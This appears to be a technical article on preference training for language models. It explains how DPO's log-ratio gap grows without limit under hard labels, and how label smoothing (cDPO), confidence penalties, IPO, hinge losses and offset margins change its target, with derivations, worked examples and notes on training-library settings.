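# Penalizing confident preferences between a model's own responses: label smoothing, robust losses and margins in preference training

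## What it means for a model to be confident between two responses

In preference training, a language model learns from comparisons between responses. A human or machine rater picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes that response more probable relative to the other. Such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. However, the model may end up favoring one response far more strongly than the comparisons justify. Several techniques limit how strongly it can favor either response. One is label smoothing, which trains on slightly uncertain labels instead of certain ones.

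Some of the differences a model learns between responses are real, and some are accidents of who labeled the pair. Whether a penalty on strong preferences helps depends on which of these it removes. To find out, we first have to define "strong", because these penalties act on a quantity that is easy to mistake for something else.

### From a comparison to a loss

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words). This product is tiny for a response of a few hundred tokens, so it is easier to work with its natural logarithm, which is measured in nats. A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

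*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples, sample two responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, and ask people which they prefer. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model then serves as the reference model, which is used to measure how much the model changes during training. Many developers, however, reuse public datasets whose responses came from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference model on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the source of the data. The two responses in a pair may therefore be ones the current model would not write.

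To turn picks into numbers, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a score, or reward, $r$, and that the chance of the first beating the second depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

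Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%, a lead of 2.2 gives 90%, and no finite lead gives 100%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to use this model, fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to maximize the reward minus a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the trained model, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to all responses.

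Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. The RLHF objective has a known best solution, in which the model's probability for a response is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Rafailov and colleagues solved that expression for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

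The last term cancels in the difference between two rewards. So any language model defines an implicit reward, $\beta$ times its log-ratio to the reference model, and developers can fit that reward directly to the comparisons. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) lists Llama 3 and OLMo among the larger projects that have done this.

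### The gap between two responses

Putting the implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves one number that depends on the model being trained. It is the log-ratio gap,

$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)},$$

or how much more training has raised the log-probability of the first response than that of the second. The letter follows Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, who call it a preference score. Other papers write of a margin, sometimes with $\beta$ already multiplied in. Here $\beta h$ is the scaled gap, and $\sigma(\beta h)$ is the implied preference: the probability, read off the model, that the first response is the better one. If the first response won the comparison, the DPO loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$.

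Training starts with the model identical to the reference model, so every gap is zero and every implied preference is 50%, however good or bad the responses are. If training then raises the log-probability of the first response by 9 nats and lowers that of the second by 13, the gap is 22 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the sample code of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the scaled gap is 2.2 and the implied preference for the first response is about 90%.

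The 22-nat gap behind a 90% preference is a factor of 3.6 billion in raw odds, but the change per token is small. If each response is 200 tokens long, the gap averages 0.055 nats per token across both responses, an average change of 5 to 6% in each token's probability. The preference that a gap implies depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same 22 nats would imply a preference of 99.998%.

### Why a hard label sets no target

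A hard label records only which response won. The gradient of the DPO loss on such a pair, meaning the direction and size of the push that training gives the model, is

$$-\beta\, \sigma(-\beta h)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_2 \mid x)\big].$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. The factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ weights the step and equals one minus the implied preference. Rafailov and colleagues stress the benefit that pairs the model orders wrongly get the most weight. On pairs the model already orders correctly, the weight shrinks as the gap grows, as these values for $\beta = 0.1$ show.

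| Gap $h$ (nats) | Implied preference | Gradient weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.313 |
| 22 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| 46 | 99% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 69 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With a hard label, the weight never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers the loss a little and no finite gap minimizes it. A soft label, which gives a probability of winning, can put the minimum at a finite gap. If the data recorded that 80% of raters prefer the first response, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of 13.9 nats, where the implied preference is exactly 80%.

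Fisch and colleagues proved this for a simple case in which no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. Every global minimum of the DPO loss then has an infinite gap on every training pair, for any positive $\beta$. The coefficient can slow the gap's growth but cannot keep it finite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) had made the same point with two responses. If one always wins, the optimal model gives the other probability zero, however strong the KL penalty that DPO supposedly contains.

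*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) models an actual training run as stopping when the push on a pair, $\beta\sigma(-\beta h)$, falls below a tolerance $\tau$ that combines gradient noise, learning-rate decay and the limited length of the run. The final implied preference is then $1 - \tau/\beta$, which does not depend on how many people would have agreed with the label. The paper's experiments also suggest that $\beta$ alone does not determine how far the model moves. In runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at a fixed learning rate, the final KL divergence was 0.83 nats per token at $\beta = 0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$, but it also fell toward zero when $\beta$ was very small.

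### One label can stand for a near-tie

An unbounded gap would do little harm if nearly everyone agreed with every label, but most datasets don't show how widely their labels are shared. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority either use a single rater or publish only the aggregate verdict, and they warn against confusing one person's vote with a preference that everybody holds. Even a unanimous vote from three raters doesn't establish that nearly everyone agrees. If 80% of people prefer the first response, three raters will all pick it about half the time.

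Detecting a preference takes many more judgments when it is close to a tie. Using a formula from *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026), it takes about 730 judgments to reliably tell a 56% preference from a coin flip. Lee writes about win rates between whole models, but the arithmetic is the same for a single pair of responses.

Repeated labels on the same pairs suggest that such cases are common. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyzed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated every pair. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. Some of these disagreements will be one expert calling a tie where the other saw a winner, so the 2,885 pairs on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts are more telling. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. A developer who had hired only one of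 the groups would have seen unanimous labels on those pairs, and DPO would have pushed the gap without limit in the direction that group chose.

DPO has no way to treat such a pair more gently, because its loss uses the direction of a preference but not its strength (*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, 2026). At the start of training, a pair whose label is close to a coin flip gets the same weight of 0.5 as a pair with an obvious winner. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) argue in *PLC-DPO* that a pair of similarly good or similarly bad responses should not produce a strong push toward either one.

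One partial defense of DPO is that the proof by Fisch and colleagues gives each response its own parameter, whereas responses in a real network share parameters. If near-ties get their labels more or less at random, some will push the model toward longer answers, for example, and others toward shorter ones, and much of the effect will cancel. The gaps on those pairs could then stay small without any penalty. Fisch and colleagues reply that their assumption is more realistic than it looks, because models have billions of parameters and far fewer training pairs, so they can fit each pair by its peculiarities. How much cancels probably varies with the model, the data and the length of training.

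### Three things called confidence

In ordinary speech, calling a model "confident" between two responses might mean that there is a large gap between them, that the model is much more likely to produce the first, or that its text contains phrases like "I am certain". A model can fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

The gap measures only how much the winner's log-probability has changed relative to the loser's since the reference model. A gap of 22 nats can arise when the winner's log-probability falls by 5 nats and the loser's falls by 27. Fisch and colleagues show that in their simple case the DPO loss can reach its minimum even as the probabilities of the winning responses shrink toward zero and nearly all the probability goes to responses that are not in the data.

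How probable a response is depends also on where the reference model started. Suppose the reference model makes response A 1000 times as probable as response B. That is a head start of 6.9 nats, and it may have nothing to do with quality: A could simply be shorter, with fewer token probabilities to multiply. If the gap is zero, the implied preference is 50%, yet the trained model still produces A 1000 times as often as B. To make the two equally probable, training would have to move the gap to −6.9 nats, which at $\beta = 0.1$ is an implied preference of only 33% for A. A penalty on the size of the gap resists that move exactly as much as it resists a move to a million to one in A's favor. Such a penalty therefore pulls the model toward the reference model, and not toward equal probabilities. (A KL penalty also pulls toward the reference model, and under certain conditions on where the pairs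 come from the two nearly coincide.)

The same head start explains why a model can learn raters' preference and still rarely produce the response they prefer. Chen and colleagues derived that perfect training would multiply the reference model's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. If 60% of raters prefer B and $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so odds of 1000 to 1 against B would fall only to about 17 to 1 against. In practice the order rarely changes. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, the loss fell steadily, but by the point of lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly by probability.

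Confidence about facts is also different from confidence between two responses. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's confidence in its answers with its accuracy, and found that the two matched well after supervised fine-tuning but less well after DPO. This is a real drawback of preference training, but it concerns whether an answer is correct. A model could be badly overconfident about its answers while its gaps between pairs of responses were reasonable, or the reverse.

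### Good order, honest numbers

A set of gaps can be judged on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to order better responses above worse ones, and it depends on the signs of the gaps. Calibration is agreement between implied preferences and how often responses are actually preferred. One can check it by sorting pairs into bins by implied preference and seeing whether, for example, the first response wins about 90% of the comparisons in the 90% bin. Halving every gap keeps its sign, so discrimination doesn't change, but at $\beta = 0.1$ a 22-nat gap then implies 75% instead of 90%, which improves calibration if the true rate is 75%.

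Shrinking the gaps can do harm even if their signs stay the same. Suppose training has taken two pairs, each with one hard label, to the same gap of 46 nats. Nine in ten people would agree with the label on the first pair, while people split evenly on the second. The right gaps at $\beta = 0.1$ are 22 nats and zero. A penalty that cuts both gaps to 4.6 nats causes flattening, a loss of learned preference that removes real distinctions along with false ones. It removes most of the false distinction in the second pair, but also most of the real one in the first, where the probability of the better response relative to the other has grown by a factor of 100 when it should have grown by a factor of billions. A penalty that depends only on the gap has the same effect on both pairs, since their gaps and labels are identical. The first pair can keep more of its gap than the second only because of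 the rest of the training data, for instance if labels on similar pairs keep pushing the first gap up while the labels on pairs like the second cancel out.

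## Label smoothing and conservative DPO

Label smoothing gives the DPO loss the finite target that hard labels lack. The technique predates preference training and began as a way to keep image classifiers from overfitting.

### From image classes to preference pairs

An image classifier assigns probabilities to a fixed list of classes, and its training targets are usually 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Finite scores can't produce exactly those probabilities, so training keeps raising the score of the correct class, much as DPO keeps widening the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. In 2015, Szegedy and colleagues proposed label smoothing, which takes a small share ε of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1, the target becomes 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each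 of the others.

Label smoothing soon spread beyond images. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) tested it on digit recognition, photo classification, language modeling, translation and speech recognition. The best value of ε was 0.1 in most of these tasks, and the gains were usually small, such as a drop in error rate from 23.2% to 21.6% on one speech benchmark.

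Most labels in such datasets are clearly correct, so ε serves only to reduce overfitting. Preference labels are often wrong or contested, so for them ε is also an estimate of how often that happens. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trace label smoothing for preferences to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, who named it conservative DPO, or cDPO. They note that other researchers have used the same loss to train the reward model in RLHF.

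### The loss and its target

For a pair whose first response won the comparison, the cDPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta h) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta h), \qquad 0 \le \varepsilon < \tfrac12.$$

The first term is the DPO loss for the label as recorded, and the second is the DPO loss for the opposite label. The same ε smooths the labels twice as much here as in the image recipe. With two classes and ε = 0.1, the image recipe would give targets of 0.95 and 0.05, because half of the redistributed probability goes back to the winner, while cDPO gives targets of 0.9 and 0.1.

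To find the gradient weight, note that the derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(-z)$, and that $\sigma(\beta h)$ and $\sigma(-\beta h)$ add up to 1. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}}{\partial h} = -\beta\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-\beta h) - \varepsilon\,\sigma(\beta h)\big] = -\beta\big[\sigma(-\beta h) - \varepsilon\big].$$

Under DPO the weight was $\sigma(-\beta h)$, so smoothing lowers it by ε on every pair. It reaches zero when $\sigma(-\beta h) = \varepsilon$, or

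$$\beta h = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

where the implied preference is exactly 1 − ε. Beyond that point the weight is negative. Training then lowers the winner's probability relative to the loser's, even though the model and the label agree about which is better. At ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 30 nats has a weight of 0.047 − 0.1 = −0.053, so training narrows its gap.

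| ε | Target implied preference | Target gap at β = 0.1 | Weight at a gap of 0 | Weight at a gap of 69 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 100% | none | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 46 nats | 0.49 | −0.009 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 22 nats | 0.40 | −0.099 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 8.5 nats | 0.20 | −0.299 |

Since $\log\sigma(\beta h) - \log\sigma(-\beta h) = \beta h$, the loss also has a simpler form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta h) + \varepsilon\beta h.$$

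Smoothing therefore adds εβ to the loss for every nat by which the recorded winner leads. This rate stays constant as the gap grows, so the weight never falls below −ε, however far the pair has overshot its target. The same rate applies to pairs that the model orders wrongly. If the recorded winner trails by 22 nats, ε = 0.1 cuts the weight that would correct the order from 0.9 to 0.8.

With ε = 0.1, the target gap is 4.4 nats at β = 0.5, compared with 22 nats at β = 0.1. A developer who copies ε from a project with a different β therefore gets the same implied preference but a different target gap.

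Many runs may end before the gaps reach the target. Suppose plain DPO would stop with typical gaps of around 10 nats. An ε of 0.01 would then change little, since the weight at 10 nats only falls from 0.27 to 0.26. An ε of 0.1 would lower it to 0.17. Its main effect would be to slow learning, and few pairs would be pushed back.

### Mistaken labels and divided opinion

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive the cDPO loss by assuming that each recorded label had probability ε of being flipped from the true preference. The model's probability for a recorded label is then $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(\beta h) + \varepsilon\sigma(-\beta h)$, and the exact loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Jensen's inequality shows that the cDPO loss is never smaller, so cDPO minimizes an upper bound on the exact loss.

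However, the two losses behave differently on a single hard label. The exact loss keeps falling toward $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$ as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. Replacing the exact loss with the bound creates a finite target, an implied preference of $1-\varepsilon$. If labeling mistakes were the only problem, there would be no particular reason to stop there, because the model could be nearly certain which response is better and still expect a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels to be wrong.

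Real disagreement between people is a better justification for the target. If a share 1 − ε of a group would agree with each recorded label, the cDPO loss equals the average DPO loss over the whole group, and 1 − ε is the right implied preference. This requires every label to have the same level of support, but the repeated ratings in MultiPref suggest that support varies a lot.

That makes ε hard to choose. *ROPO* (2024) cites many studies that found noise in 20% to 40% of preference labels, whether the annotators were people or language models. Setting ε to those rates at β = 0.1 would put the target gap at 13.9 nats for 20% noise and 4.1 nats for 40%. But these rates are averages, so the target would be too low for obvious choices and too high for near-ties. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate as known in their theory, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation, picking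 the value that works best on held-out data.

Smoothing can also count the same disagreement twice. If the training data contain many votes on a pair and the first response wins a share $q$ of them, the average cDPO loss is lowest at an implied preference of $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)q$. With $q$ = 80% and ε = 0.1 that is 74%, so the target gap is 10.5 nats when the votes alone would put it at 13.9. (Robust DPO, or rDPO, changes the loss to remove this kind of bias.)

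### One epsilon for all pairs, or one label for each

Soft labels can differ from pair to pair. If $p$ is the probability that the first response of a given pair wins, the loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta h) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta h),$$

the gradient weight is $p - \sigma(\beta h)$, and the target gap is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Label smoothing is the special case in which every recorded winner gets $p = 1-\varepsilon$. Pair-specific labels could instead give an obvious winner 0.99 and a near-tie 0.55, for target gaps of 46 and 2 nats at β = 0.1. Uniform smoothing with ε = 0.1 would send both to 22.

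The extra information can come from the share of raters who chose each response, or from an algorithm that estimates how reliable each label is. *RE-PO*, for example, infers the probability that each label is correct using expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model. Either estimate may be wrong, and if it is wrong with high confidence, the original problem returns for that pair.

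Vote shares from a few raters also need smoothing. Three votes out of three give $p = 1$, which again has no finite target. Adding one imaginary vote to each side makes the share four out of five and the target 13.9 nats. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020), which compares smoothing methods for language generation, similarly describes label smoothing as adding a small constant to the count for every label. The imaginary votes matter less as the number of raters grows. Thirty votes out of thirty would become 31 out of 32, with a target of 34 nats, whereas a fixed ε of 0.1 would keep the target at 22 nats for any unanimous vote.

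### The same loss as a penalty

For preference pairs, changing the labels through label smoothing is equivalent to leaving them alone and adding a penalty for strong preferences in either direction. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) prove this in Theorem 3.3 of *CREAM*, for a method in which a language model ranks its own responses.

Write $\ell_+ = -\log\sigma(\beta h)$ for the DPO loss on the recorded label and $\ell_- = -\log\sigma(-\beta h)$ for the loss on its reverse. The uniform-label penalty is their sum, $R = \ell_+ + \ell_-$. It is the same for a gap of $h$ and a gap of $-h$, and it is smallest at zero. Adding λ times the penalty to the DPO loss gives

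$$\ell_+ + \lambda R = (1+\lambda)\,\ell_+ + \lambda\,\ell_- = (1+2\lambda)\left[\frac{1+\lambda}{1+2\lambda}\,\ell_+ + \frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda}\,\ell_-\right].$$

The two fractions add up to 1, so the bracket is the cDPO loss with

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \lambda = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

An ε of 0.1 corresponds to λ = 0.125, and an ε of 0.3 to λ = 0.75. However large λ becomes, ε stays below one half, so the penalty alone can never make the model prefer the losing response.

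The factor 1 + 2λ makes the gradients larger without moving the minimum. If the objective has other terms, their weights must change too. Wang and colleagues divide their supervised fine-tuning loss by 1 + 2λ to keep the two objectives equivalent. The penalty must also act on the same labeled pairs as the DPO loss. On additional pairs without labels, no other term opposes the penalty, so it pulls their gaps toward zero.

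The penalty also differs from giving the DPO loss less weight. Multiplying the loss by 0.8 shrinks the gradient on every pair but never reverses it, so the margin still has no finite target. Wang and colleagues stress this distinction and compare reducing the weight to lowering the learning rate.

The name "uniform-label penalty" comes from its link to the KL divergence between two distributions over the outcome of the comparison. One is the uniform distribution $u$, which gives each response a 50% chance of winning. The other is the implied preference $P$, which gives the first response $\sigma(\beta h)$. From the definition of the divergence,

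$$\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, P) = -\log 2 - \tfrac12\log\sigma(\beta h) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta h) = \tfrac12 R - \log 2,$$

and therefore

$$R = 2\,\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, P) + 2\log 2.$$

Lemma 3.2 of the CREAM paper leaves out the last term, which is a constant. At a gap of zero, the penalty is about 1.386 and the divergence is zero, so the two sides of the lemma cannot be equal. The omission doesn't affect training, because the gradient of a constant is zero. This KL divergence compares two probability distributions over which response in a single pair is better, and it is separate from the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model.

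The paper also defines the mixing weight $\mathcal{C}_\lambda$ inconsistently, which could matter to someone implementing it. In the main text, the weight is (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ) and multiplies the loss on the original label. In the appendix, it is λ/(1 + 2λ) and multiplies the loss on the reversed label. Each definition is correct by itself, but the main text also gives $\mathcal{C}_\lambda$ as 0 when λ is 0, which is true only of the appendix's definition. Using that value in the main text's formula would train the model on reversed labels alone. Like the main text, the paper's algorithm applies the weight to the loss on the original label.

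### The entropy penalty from classification

Pereyra and colleagues compared label smoothing with the confidence penalty, a similar method that rewards the classifier for high entropy, meaning a more evenly spread distribution. Apart from a constant, this adds $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,u)$ to the loss, whereas label smoothing adds $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,P)$. (Their formula for label smoothing has a minus sign before the KL term, which would reward confidence; *Generalized Entropy Regularization* gives it with a plus.) The appendix proof of CREAM's Lemma 3.2 also ends with the distributions in the confidence penalty's order, although the paper defines its penalty in the label-smoothing order.

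Reversing the order matters most when the gap is large. Applied to a preference pair with strength γ, the confidence penalty changes the DPO gradient weight to

$$\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[1 - \gamma\,\beta h\,\sigma(\beta h)\big].$$

This also reaches zero at a finite gap. At β = 0.1, that gap is 22 nats with γ = 0.506, the same as with ε = 0.1. The two methods compare as follows at these settings.

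| Gap (nats) | Weight with label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Weight with confidence penalty, γ = 0.506 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 46 | −0.090 | −0.013 |
| 69 | −0.099 | −0.003 |

The confidence penalty has no effect on the first steps of training and little effect on pairs whose gap is already far above the target. Its divergence can never exceed log 2, so slightly shrinking a large gap barely reduces the penalty. Label smoothing still reduces large gaps at close to full strength, so it is better for correcting gaps that are already extreme, for instance when a developer adds the penalty partway through training.

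The classification experiments, none of which involved preferences between responses, don't settle whether the confidence penalty or label smoothing works better. On a standard language-modeling benchmark, the confidence penalty lowered perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) from 78.4 to 74.7, while label smoothing lowered it only to 76.6. Label smoothing did better on the speech benchmark, where the confidence penalty had an error rate of 22.0%, and slightly better on translation. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* objects that Pereyra and colleagues tried only a few strengths of each method on translation, so the translation result may partly reflect tuning.

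Pereyra and colleagues also describe a version of the penalty that applies only when entropy falls below a threshold. For preference pairs, a threshold of 0.325 nats would mean penalizing a pair only once its implied preference passed 90%. In their early experiments, training converged faster with the threshold, but it added another setting to tune, and they mostly did without it.

### The smoothing setting in training libraries

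Most libraries offer smoothing as a single number for the whole dataset and leave it off by default. PyTorch's *DPOLoss* page for the torchtune library lists a `label_smoothing` argument with a default of 0.0. EasyDeL's *dpo config* page lists the same argument and default, and describes smoothing as helping to prevent overconfidence.

Hugging Face has changed how it documents the `label_smoothing` setting in TRL, its widely used library for preference training. The *DPO Trainer* page for version 0.9.4 told users to set it between 0 and 0.5 to get cDPO, and to also select a separate "robust" loss if they wanted rDPO. The current page (the latest stable release is 1.10.0) no longer mentions cDPO. It describes the setting only for the robust loss, where 0.1 is a typical value, and for a method called EXO, where 0.001 is recommended. Someone who follows the current page and sets 0.1 with the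 robust loss will therefore train with rDPO, which affects the gap differently from cDPO.

TRL's configuration also contains `label_smoothing_factor`, which comes from Hugging Face's general-purpose trainer. That trainer uses it to smooth labels in ordinary classification and next-token prediction, so it is not a substitute for cDPO.

These differences make it worth computing the loss by hand for one pair. At a scaled gap of 2.2 in favor of the recorded winner, plain DPO gives 0.105 and cDPO with ε = 0.1 gives 0.325. A gap of zero can't distinguish the two losses, since both are 0.693 there.

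## Margins that cap the gap and margins that widen it

Label smoothing gives the gap a finite target by changing the labels. Other methods keep the labels and change the loss, usually with a number that their papers call a margin. These methods are all called "margin-based", but they can have opposite effects on confidence. In some, the margin acts as a cap, because widening the gap beyond it no longer lowers the loss. In others, the loss subtracts the margin from the gap, so training widens the gap to compensate.

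### Losses with a ceiling

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat DPO and its relatives as one family. Each loss is a function $f(\beta h)$ of the scaled gap, with the recorded winner as the first response. The function must slope downward at zero so that training begins by raising the winner relative to the loser. Its shape at large gaps determines whether it caps the gap. DPO's logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\beta h})$, and the exponential loss, $e^{-\beta h}$, keep decreasing as the gap grows. A squared loss rises after its minimum, and a hinge loss goes flat.

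The squared loss is identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed as a replacement for DPO. In the form that *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives, the loss and its gradient are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\beta h - \tfrac12\right)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}}{\partial h} = 2\beta\left(\beta h - \tfrac12\right).$$

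The gradient is zero at $h = 1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 nats at β = 0.1. The implied preference there is σ(½), or 62%, which is also the target in cDPO with ε near 0.38.

The one half in IPO's target gap, 1/(2β), comes from counting each comparison in both orders. IPO fits the gap to 1/β when the first response won and to zero when it lost. With the winner first, the gap is h, so the comparison contributes $(h - 1/\beta)^2$. With the loser first, the gap is −h and the target is zero, so it contributes $h^2$. The average of the two is smallest at h = 1/(2β).

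IPO and cDPO can have the same target gap but treat pairs far from it differently. IPO's push toward the target grows in proportion to the distance from it, while cDPO's push has a fixed maximum. At a gap of 46 nats, IPO pushes back 8 times as hard as it pushed forward at the start of training, while cDPO with ε = 0.38 pushes back only 3 times as hard.

The hinge loss comes from sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). In the version that Tang and colleagues use,

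$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \max(0,\; 1 - \beta h), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}}{\partial h} = \begin{cases} -\beta & \text{if } \beta h < 1,\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if } \beta h > 1.\end{cases}$$

The push to widen the gap stays constant until the gap reaches 1/β (10 nats at β = 0.1), where the implied preference is 73%. After that, the pair contributes no gradient, so if training on other pairs widens its gap to 50 nats, the loss does not shrink it again.

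The original method, *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), instead applied the hinge to the raw log-probabilities, with a margin of 1.0 and no reference model, and added a term that keeps a target text probable. The hinge therefore stops affecting a pair once the winner is $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable as the loser. The log-ratio gap at that point depends on the starting model. It can be zero if the winner began 1000 times as probable as the loser, but it has to reach 7.9 nats if the loser began 1000 times as probable as the winner.

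Capping the gap also doesn't limit other changes in the model. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on human-labeled summaries from other models, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the model's summaries kept getting longer. Even the best checkpoint's summaries averaged 41 words, up from 24 before training. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *C-3DPO* that both responses can still become less likely, as they can under DPO.

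### The same β can mean different ceilings

Papers scale the IPO loss in at least three ways. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) uses $\left(h - 1/(2\tau)\right)^2$, with τ in place of β. Its minimum is also at 5 nats for τ = 0.1, but the loss and its gradient are 100 times as large as in the form above, so a learning rate tuned for one may not suit the other. Tang and colleagues use $(\beta h - 1)^2$, which at β = 0.1 moves the minimum to 10 nats and the implied preference to 73%. Their β = 0.2 gives the same minimum as β = 0.1 in the other two. Comparing "IPO at β = 0.1" across papers therefore requires working out the gap at which each loss reaches its minimum.

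### Losses that subtract a margin

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, try to make DPO take the strength of a preference into account. Their method, ODPO, subtracts an offset Δ inside the logistic loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta h - \Delta), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}}}{\partial h} = -\beta\,\sigma(\Delta - \beta h).$$

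The offset grows with the difference between the two responses' scores, which can come from human ratings or a classifier. A multiplier α scales the offset, and α = 0 gives DPO. Amini and colleagues derive the loss by adding random noise to each implicit reward. DPO's σ(βh) is then the probability that the winner's noisy reward is higher, and σ(βh − Δ) is the probability that it is higher by at least Δ.

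The offset Δ shifts the whole DPO gradient curve to the right by Δ/β nats. When the scaled gap equals Δ, the gradient weight is still one half, the same as DPO gives a pair it has not yet trained on. The offset therefore doesn't cap the gap, although the method is described as requiring the winner to lead by Δ, which sounds like a ceiling. At β = 0.1, an offset of 1 shifts the curve by 10 nats, so a run that ends when the gradient weight falls below some fixed level will end with a gap 10 nats wider than under DPO.

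The table gives the push toward a wider gap, in units of β, for β = 0.1. A negative number means training narrows the gap.

| Gap (nats) | DPO | ODPO, Δ = 1 | IPO | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −22 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 5.4 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.50 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 0.23 | −3.4 | 0 |
| 46 | 0.010 | 0.027 | −8.2 | 0 |

The differences are just as large when a pair has many votes instead of one label. If a share $q$ of voters prefers the first response, and the loss applies the same offset to each voter's chosen response, the average losses are lowest at these gaps (again for β = 0.1).

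| Share preferring the first response | DPO | Fixed offset, Δ = 1 | IPO | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 39.0 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | 5.0 | 10 or more |

An offset of 1 turns an 80% majority into an implied preference of 90%. The hinge gives a slight majority and an overwhelming one the same gap, so it preserves the order of the responses but not the strength of the preference. IPO shrinks every gap but keeps their ranking, because its target is $(q - \tfrac12)/\beta$. Its gaps look badly underconfident if the sigmoid is applied to the scaled gap, which turns the 80% majority into 57%. For a two-response problem, though, adding one half to the scaled gap recovers the 80%.

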